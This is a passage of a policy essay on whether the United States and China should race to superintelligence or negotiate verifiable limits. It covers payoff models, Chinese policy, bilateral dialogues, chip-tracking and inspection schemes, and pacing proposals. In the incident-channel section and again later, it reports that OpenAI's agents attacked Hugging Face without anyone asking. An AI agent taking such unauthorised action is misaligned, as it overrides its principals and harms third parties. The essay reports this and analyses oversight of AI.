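At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, a government that dreaded Chinese domination would pause only if it were at least 84% sure that China would too. The game would still be a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint would still be the best outcome, but a cautious president could reasonably refuse to rely on China's restraint. People who agree completely about the danger of AI can disagree about a sprint because some fear Chinese domination more than others.

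A commenter notes that winning might be worth far more than the post assumes, for example to a leader who thought superintelligence would cure ageing. For such a leader, pausing would make sense only if the chance of ruin were much higher.

In these models, each government chooses once, under uncertainty, and cannot change course. But if a country with a lead restrains and then finds that China is sprinting, it can start its own sprint with whatever lead remains, so misplaced trust would do it less harm than the tables suggest. A country that sprints and then finds that China had been holding back may not be able to undo the mistake, because it would have to persuade a frightened rival, by then probably sprinting itself, that it had really stopped. This is a good reason to try restraint first, as long as the lead is longer than the time it would take to notice a Chinese sprint. With a lead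 of seven months, whether that holds depends on how quickly America could notice.

Even proof that China was sprinting would not automatically justify sprinting too. Abraham and colleagues assume that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, and acknowledge that a different assumption could change the result. If a second project made disaster much more likely, a country that feared disaster enough might do better to slow the Chinese project, by sabotage or by cutting off its chips, than to start a reckless one of its own.

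## Whether the United States and China could reach an agreement and check it

Holding back makes sense for the United States if China is likely to hold back too, or if the United States would notice China racing ahead in time to respond. Supporters of building first usually think that China is already racing and that it would cheat on an agreement without anyone catching it.

### Whether China is already sprinting

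Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, thinks the story of a race to superintelligence is mostly American. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that American company heads, essayists and officials treated the race as fact but showed little evidence that the Chinese government had joined it. He thinks the story gives companies an excuse to resist regulation and could push China into racing.

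Chinese policy mostly supports his view. In its 2017 AI plan, the government aimed to lead the world by 2030, mainly in research and industry. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to concentrate on applications. That August the government set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country can meet those targets with cheap, good-enough models.

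China's chip policy is better evidence than its plans of whether it is racing to superintelligence. A government in such a race would presumably take every good chip it could get, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on Nvidia's H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which would be odd for a government seeking dominance to allow. However, turning down the H200 is consistent with China expecting a long contest and wanting to stop depending on American suppliers.

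Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than the government's plans do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that his goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point toward superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The Chinese state's national AI fund, set up in January 2025, had 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). By comparison, the four largest American technology companies spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 alone. The Chinese sums look small for a Manhattan Project, but they understate how hard Chinese companies are trying, because export controls stop them from spending as much as they would like on chips.

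The companies get round those controls where they can. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that, by the end of 2027, China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast predates America's November restrictions on renting. The companies are behaving like competitors in a commercial race, much as their American rivals do, and this does not show that the government has ordered a sprint.

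China also controls exports of minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. On 24 November, a week after Washington tightened its chip rules, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of some of these controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options". The Straits Times also reports that Xi wants stable relations with America before a party congress in 2027. If China's government expected the next year or two to decide the future of the world, it would probably worry less about a trade truce.

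Chinese officials also talk about losing control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned against letting countries compete in AI without any order, and official safety guidelines list uncontrollable AI among the long-term risks. In November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in asking the leading country to be careful. But the Communist Party has its own reason to mean them, since it tolerates no rival source of power inside China. Shanghai AI Lab has also tested models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's.

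The Chinese government was probably not sprinting toward superintelligence in late 2026, but the reason is less clear. If its leaders do not believe that superintelligence is close, a spectacular American breakthrough could change their minds. If they would like to sprint but lack the chips, then chip controls are already imposing some of the restraint that an agreement would have to impose. In either case, America can't assume that China will race whatever happens, or that Chinese restraint will last.

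### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed its risks and how to govern it but published no agreement. The Chinese side used the meeting to object to American restrictions, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on China's state radio. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* describes a later promise to meet again, but President Biden left office before they met.

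Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, since no leader is eager to let a machine start a nuclear war. Neither accepted inspections.

The United States and China revived talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. In July, former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talking would also teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses, which gives even a government that intends to win a race a reason to attend.

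The first meeting took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it together. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism. This lets senior officials discuss AI regularly, but it also ties the talks to a trade truce that expires in January 2027.

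Later that month Xi came to Washington, and he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which doesn't mean the subject is superintelligence in the stricter sense. China calls it an AI dialogue, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

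The governments also expect different things from the dialogue. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments would share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His other topics included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China has more support at the United Nations than in two-way talks with Washington. When asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI, a Chinese spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

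Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American restrictions on renting chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. This would cover far more than the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has explained whether an officer would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole campaign at once.

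UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December there seemed to be no public account of whether it had taken place, or of any result. Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel could do

A channel for warnings needs little trust. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. If similar agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them.

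Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a law or rule making its AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for contacting each other, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country, and hire technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, whom VOA also interviewed, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and thought that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

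The channel would be of little use against a secret sprint, because a government racing ahead would have no reason to report an accident that revealed its project, and might even send a false message to hide one. The channel would still lower one danger of the race, a war over something neither government did on purpose.

### Why doubters expect little more

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree to. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Stafford and Trager's bargain also breaks down when the country behind is that close.

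Military diplomacy is slow too, even though it deals with ships and aircraft, which are much easier to observe than computer code. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes regular talks between the two armed forces, including November meetings on preventing crises and on unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

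China would also object to a limit that kept it behind the United States. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) said that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the others'. Beijing would presumably say the same about freezing each country's AI at its current level. It would more easily accept the same ceiling for both countries, because China could still catch up.

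A common ceiling would limit America more than China, which has fewer chips and is further from reaching it. Some American analysts refuse to consider easing chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and China has complained about those controls since Geneva. But Beijing might accept an agreement without getting chips in return if it stopped the American project Beijing had most reason to fear. Washington might be harder to persuade. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and the next day in Washington he repeated to reporters his September claim that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese economist Cui Fan thinks America wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. The American position in late 2026 is at least as large an obstacle to an agreement as China's, although the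 argument for building first blames China.

Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of universities and think tanks that brings together experts from both countries. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run one such series of talks since 2019. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that more than 30 people at one round discussed how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control". Negotiators can't write a rule against loss of control if the two sides define it differently.

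David Sacks, the investor Trump picked as his AI adviser, has made the more basic objection that nobody could verify whether China was complying, so an agreement would only slow down the side that kept its word. Whether he is right depends on what the two sides agree to do. An agreement to warn each other about accidents needs no inspection. An agreement to keep humans in military decisions would be almost impossible to inspect, since an army can change its software in minutes. Inspection matters less there because commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, although the temptation to let machines decide faster would grow in a war. Verification matters most for a limit on building more powerful AI, because that is the rule each side would gain most by breaking.

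### What inspectors could see

Training a leading model takes a huge number of calculations, and so a huge number of chips. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, a type widely used since 2023, a developer would need to finish a training run in 90 days. The figures are based on each chip running at 40% of its top speed and using 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Calculations in the training run | H100 chips needed | Electric power |
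|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A run of 10²⁷ calculations needs as much power as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites can photograph its buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect whether they are giving off heat. But a run of 10²⁴ needs only about 40 servers, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer chips do the same work with less equipment.

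*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the country being checked. Satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI companies requires the country's permission. Tracking a chip's location, or having it report on its own work, requires changing the hardware or regulating it.

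The chip factory is the most useful place to start counting, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for machines and memory. Inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory, then visit data centres later to check that the chips were still there. Uranium inspectors do something similar when they compare a country's stocks with its records. The method works less well for chips already sold, because nobody kept such a register from the start.

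Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a compact record of the model weights held in its memory, and the company using the chips would keep enough information about its training runs to explain those records. An inspector would take a sample of chips, ask the company to show which declared run produced each record, and repeat parts of the training to check the answer. The company could keep most of its secrets, but it could not easily invent a training history that matched the records.

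Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. Suppose a company used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held a record of it. The chance that a random sample of 100 chips would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sample of 300 would raise it to 95%. But sampling would miss those chips if the company kept them in a building that inspectors didn't know about.

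People inside a secret project can expose violations that technical monitoring misses. If each of 500 people had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one did so, compared with 22% for 50 people. Real people don't act independently, though, and in China they would risk severe punishment. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood little of it until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors to investigate the suspicions those governments did have.

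### What inspectors could miss

Better training methods are much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can think of one at a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. Epoch AI estimated that such improvements halved the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ calculations four years from now would achieve what takes 64 times as many today. Two countries could therefore respect a limit on computing power while the models they built within it became steadily more dangerous.

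Inspectors would also struggle to separate dangerous work from ordinary business, since both run on the same chips. A record of every calculation would let them tell the two apart, but it would also expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Inspections could also reveal targets for sabotage, as they would have in 1946.

Inspectors would then need to find any hidden project before it succeeded. Arms controllers judge whether inspectors would have enough time by estimating a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

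Suppose a dangerous AI project would take a country six months with all its chips and proportionally longer with fewer. The table shows how long the project would take on a hidden share of those chips. In the last column, the secret team's methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI measured.

| Share of the country's chips hidden | Time needed if methods stay the same | Time needed if methods keep improving |
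|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 13 months |
| 7% | 86 months | 25 months |
| 2% | 300 months | 38 months |

The 7% row matches the share of computing power that the Institute for Progress expected China to get from smuggling. If a signatory could hide that much, inspectors would have about seven years to find the project without improvements in methods, and about two years with them. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, inspectors would have about 16 months. That is still much longer than America's present lead, so a country that held back under such an agreement would have more warning than it has today without one. The warning would be shorter if a signatory had only the last step left to finish.

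### Chips that enforce the rules

One proposal would build much of the inspection into the AI chips themselves. Onni Aarne and James Petrie examine its possible uses between countries in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Each chip would come with a small secure processor that monitored its use, inside a case designed to resist tampering. Anyone could examine the design, and the chip's owners could update the rules the processor checked.

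Countries could use the devices in two ways. Under a verification agreement, the chips would produce trustworthy evidence about the work they had done, and governments would decide how to react to a violation. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden work. The parties would have to sign any rule change cryptographically, so neither country could loosen the rules alone. An agreement could cover only the most dangerous data centres, or every chip powerful enough to matter.

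A country that wanted to break out of the agreement would first have to remove or defeat the devices, and the other countries would try to detect this. Using game theory, Aarne and Petrie find that a comprehensive agreement could remain stable under assumptions they consider reasonable about what governments want and how likely a catastrophe is.

A simple example shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose that a country inside the agreement can expect half of the benefits of advanced AI, which we count as 0.5. If it breaks out, everyone races. Let r be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, which counts as −1, and let w be the country's chance of winning the race if there is no catastrophe. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so breaking out pays only if

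(1 − r)w − r > 0.5

With no risk of catastrophe, breaking out is worthwhile only if the country has a better than even chance of winning. With a 10% risk, it needs a 67% chance, and with a 20% risk, 88%. Once the risk reaches 25%, no head start is enough. Fast detection shrinks the head start and so lowers the chance of winning, which can make up for a government's lack of concern about catastrophe. A very unequal agreement would be fragile. If a country could expect only a fifth of the benefits under the agreement, breaking out at a 10% risk would be worthwhile with just over a 33% chance of winning.

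Whoever controlled the devices' rules could cut off another country's computing power or use the agreement to entrench its own position. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards against such abuse, but a government would still need to trust the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a back door, which the company denied. Washington would be just as suspicious of devices from Huawei. An open design would help, but inspectors would also have to confirm that the manufactured devices matched it.

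### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Abecassis works, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop developing more capable general AI until they could do so safely, but people could keep using existing models.

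The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would allow supervised runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and set a tighter limit on further training of existing models. A higher limit, set at the level of today's largest runs, would be much easier to monitor from space, but better methods would soon make smaller runs dangerous.

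Because such small runs are easy to hide, the draft relies on tracking chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to complete a run of 10²² calculations at the speed used above, and almost five years to complete one of 10²⁴. To finish the larger run sooner, a cheater would have to connect many small clusters or collect unregistered chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were tracked from the start.

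Chip limits can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, so the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is its most intrusive part, because governments would have to monitor what scientists study and separate forbidden work from useful computer science. The draft relies on several overlapping checks, including protection for whistleblowers. An authoritarian government could easily use the ban to silence scientists, and a democratic one would face court challenges over free speech.

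Enforcement would go far beyond what arms control treaties usually allow. Members could respond to a dangerous violation with sanctions and trade restrictions, and if those failed, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. They could also act against countries outside the agreement. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. Such enforcement would work best against small countries. If China or the United States itself broke the treaty, the other would have to choose between backing down and risking nuclear war.

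The draft's creators think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but warn that new capabilities or ways of developing AI could weaken it. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist. There are a few signs of interest, such as a call in November 2026 by Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a halt on this scale would go far beyond what Washington and Beijing have agreed to so far, which is little more than talking and warning each other.

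### How ready the tools are

Satellites, tamper-evident seals, customs records and visiting inspectors all helped check earlier arms agreements, and governments could use them on large data centres within months of deciding to. Newer tools are less ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written for RAND, Baker and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think countries could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but some of the technology had not been built or tested against determined attackers when they wrote.

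Events in 2026 suggest the same. America's November chip rule depends heavily on what exporters know about their customers. It would not need to if officials could see where chips were and who was using them. METR learned a lot about Anthropic because the company cooperated, but a Chinese government relying on such an inspection would want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* similarly notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Neither has announced inspections of the other's data centres as a topic for the dialogue. Engineers can develop and test monitoring devices without an agreement, but putting them into most of the world's AI chips through normal replacement would take several years. A government that waits for a crisis before starting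 that work will have only the older tools when it needs to negotiate.

The older tools can still verify a crude rule, such as one requiring whole data centres to be switched off. Inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is computing can easily tell when it is off, because it stops drawing power. Governments could therefore check a short pause today, but it would shut down profitable services along with dangerous research. Better tools would let them stop only the dangerous work, which would make a longer agreement far easier for either country to accept.

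## Ways to keep a lead while negotiating

Washington and Beijing may need years to prepare a lasting agreement, and many people who oppose a sprint don't want the United States to give up its lead in the meantime. Some of them have proposed ways to stay ahead while slowing down somewhat and negotiating. With any of these proposals, the measures that keep America ahead may convince Chinese leaders that a sprint has already begun.

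### Amodei's plan for pacing

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that Amodei thought as late as January 2026 that slowing down was impossible. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough but had seemed to be all that was possible. By the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

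An Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company followed the safety practices it described. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The companies would need government help, because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between competitors. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

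Those agreements would start small. The Indian Express lists a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A later agreement could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He also wants a global standards body but admits that giving it "real teeth" would be difficult, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

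Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He wants to keep that lead "as large as possible", so he would keep the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and act against smuggling, the renting of chips abroad, model theft and distillation. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years could make limits easier to negotiate.

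The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months. If Chinese progress didn't depend on America's, American companies could delay for a total of about eight months before China caught up, less than the extra year or two that Amodei would like. But Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. If each month of American delay also held China back by half a month, American companies could delay for about 16 months. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI development alone, starts from the claim that no other country can produce a frontier model.

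Ending distillation might add about seven months to the lead, according to an industry estimate that the institute cites, but it would also remove part of the reason that China slows down when America does. If China no longer slowed down at all when America did, a 15-month lead would allow 15 months of delay, slightly less than before. A crackdown on distillation might add little extra time for safety, although a longer lead would still be better protection if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough of its own.

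The plan differs from the entente strategy mainly in what the lead is for. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to turn its lead into military superiority and then offer terms. He now wants to use much of the lead to slow down, and he would start talks while China can still compete. A ban on AI help with biological weapons doesn't require China to become a democracy, either. He has changed his mind much less about the order of building and negotiating than about the speed of building. He still wants the widest possible lead, and he expects the more ambitious negotiations to go better after it has grown.

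### From an essay to proposed laws

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined five elements of a possible American law. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier. Amodei restated his approach to China as cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

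He backed three chip bills. According to the Institute for Progress, the MATCH Act would close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, especially by keeping one crucial type out of all of China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the limits on advanced chips into law, making them harder for a president to relax. The Chip Security Act would require chips to confirm their location, which would help expose smuggling.

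Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI would bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out that it couldn't. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If not, Chinese restraint could not persuade Amodei to stop, and Beijing would have less to gain by offering it.

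The evaluators have also had less access than the plan promised. Mowshowitz reports that companies are holding some back to protect their intellectual property.

### Support and opposition

Amodei's essays followed a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

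The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and later more than 1,300. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These shares are small, but many of the signers were senior. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but thinks the milder wording persuaded so many people to sign.

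Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, which would do little to slow AI development. Trump rejected the idea. Altman responded by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

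Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls Amodei's plan self-sabotage. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model that everyone else builds on, and that the plan would hurt America at both. People downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months. Leavy is right that a company can't recall a model that anyone may copy, so rules that depend on recall would heavily burden open models. But his point about open models mostly concerns commercial influence abroad, since a country can have the most popular open model without being close to superintelligence.

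Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but doesn't think the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly answers this objection. But a company that helps write the rules may favour the ones it already follows, and other governments have reason to suspect its home country of doing the same.

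### Plans designed around an agreement

The Institute for Progress answered the employees' letter with 23 recommendations. It proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. Companies that reached a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to serving customers, and everything else could continue at full speed. Engineers would meanwhile build and test verification tools, including a data centre that outsiders could fully check. The institute also wants the US to use its talks with China to write shared guidelines for managing rapid progress.

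These preparations would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. The plan's weakest part is what it offers China. Tighter controls could raise America's advantage in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times, by the institute's estimate, and in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. China would get little in return except a lower risk of accidents. That might be enough to persuade China to exchange guidelines, but probably not to accept a limit that left it two years behind.

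*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, is much more ambitious. It recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central idea as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt the development of more capable general AI and openly give up the American lead.

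According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), auditors would track 98.5% of AI chips at declared sites called "whitesites". AI would still advance quickly in the early 2030s, but the countries would pause mid-decade, once models matched human geniuses. They would use these models for alignment research before putting millions of them to work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects the slowdown itself to transform the world. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says the economy might double in size every year. According to the interview's introduction, only 8% of Americans would do paid work by the mid-2030s.

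The plan assumes that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and that about ten years would pass before anyone could do dangerous work on chips too scattered to track. Suppose inspectors tracked 98.5% of a country's chips, the country hid the rest, and a dangerous project would take six months with all its chips. If training methods improved at the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2023, the project would take about three and a half years on the hidden chips. The Institute for Progress thinks efficiency may now be improving at least tenfold a year, which would cut that to just under two years. Inspectors would have to find the project in that time, and the two governments would then have to agree on a response.

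Politics is a bigger problem for Plan A than inspection. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, notes that the plan's designers don't want any one laboratory or country to control superintelligence, so they would let Chinese companies learn American methods and catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this would make the deal attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would have the opposite problem, because Beijing would see it as containment. The disagreement Friedman describes is the hardest part of any negotiation about a lead. Better inspections can measure the gap, but the two governments would still have to agree on how large it should be.

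The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes that governments use tests of AI's abilities to define a threshold at which very rapid self-improvement seems close. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had reached it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause and did not steal American models. MacAskill expects delegates to have help from advanced AI by then, which is one reason he doesn't want to hold the convention earlier.

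A month's pause would use up about an eighth of the present lead, so even someone who favours building first might accept it. But a month is very little time to negotiate, since the talks that produced the 1972 missile agreements took about two and a half years. Another weakness is that China would have to stop its own research in exchange for a chance to be heard, knowing that the United States could restart from a stronger position when the month ended. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still have the final say, because American politicians would not accept anything else. The threshold might also be hard to agree on, since experts could dispute the test results while AI kept improving.

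Drexler wants rivals to press each other into making both sides secure. He thinks this hasn't happened partly because governments' armed forces and ministries are organised around winning, and because governments fear the other side would exploit any concession. *Coercive Cooperation* relies mainly on pressure that the arms race already creates. A government would also have allies on the other side, since some officials there would prefer mutual defence. Defence companies would lose little, because they could build the new protective systems instead of weapons.

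The weakest point is still that the defences do not yet exist. Drexler argues that advanced AI, "properly positioned", can thwart anything, but positioning it could mean measures such as monitoring gene synthesis everywhere in the world. The AI needed to design the defences might also be able to design attacks, and the first country to have it would have to choose defence. Drexler adds that a country that understood mutual security was possible but refused it would be signalling hostile intent. However, Washington could easily mistake a government that only doubted the technology would work for a hostile one.

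### Which preparations a rival could accept

Drexler cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that countries can protect themselves without frightening each other when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because ordinary business and weapons research run on the same chips. Even so, a rival can ask whether a measure would make sense for a country that intended to hold back, and how much warning the rival would have if that country changed its mind.

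By these tests, chip controls are tolerable within limits. They don't speed up American research, and they hold China back gradually and in public, so they don't threaten it with sudden defeat. China has been under them since 2022, and Xi still met Trump three days after the new restrictions in November. A hundredfold gap in computing power might be harder for China to accept than a tenfold one, particularly if Chinese leaders came to think computing power would decide a war.

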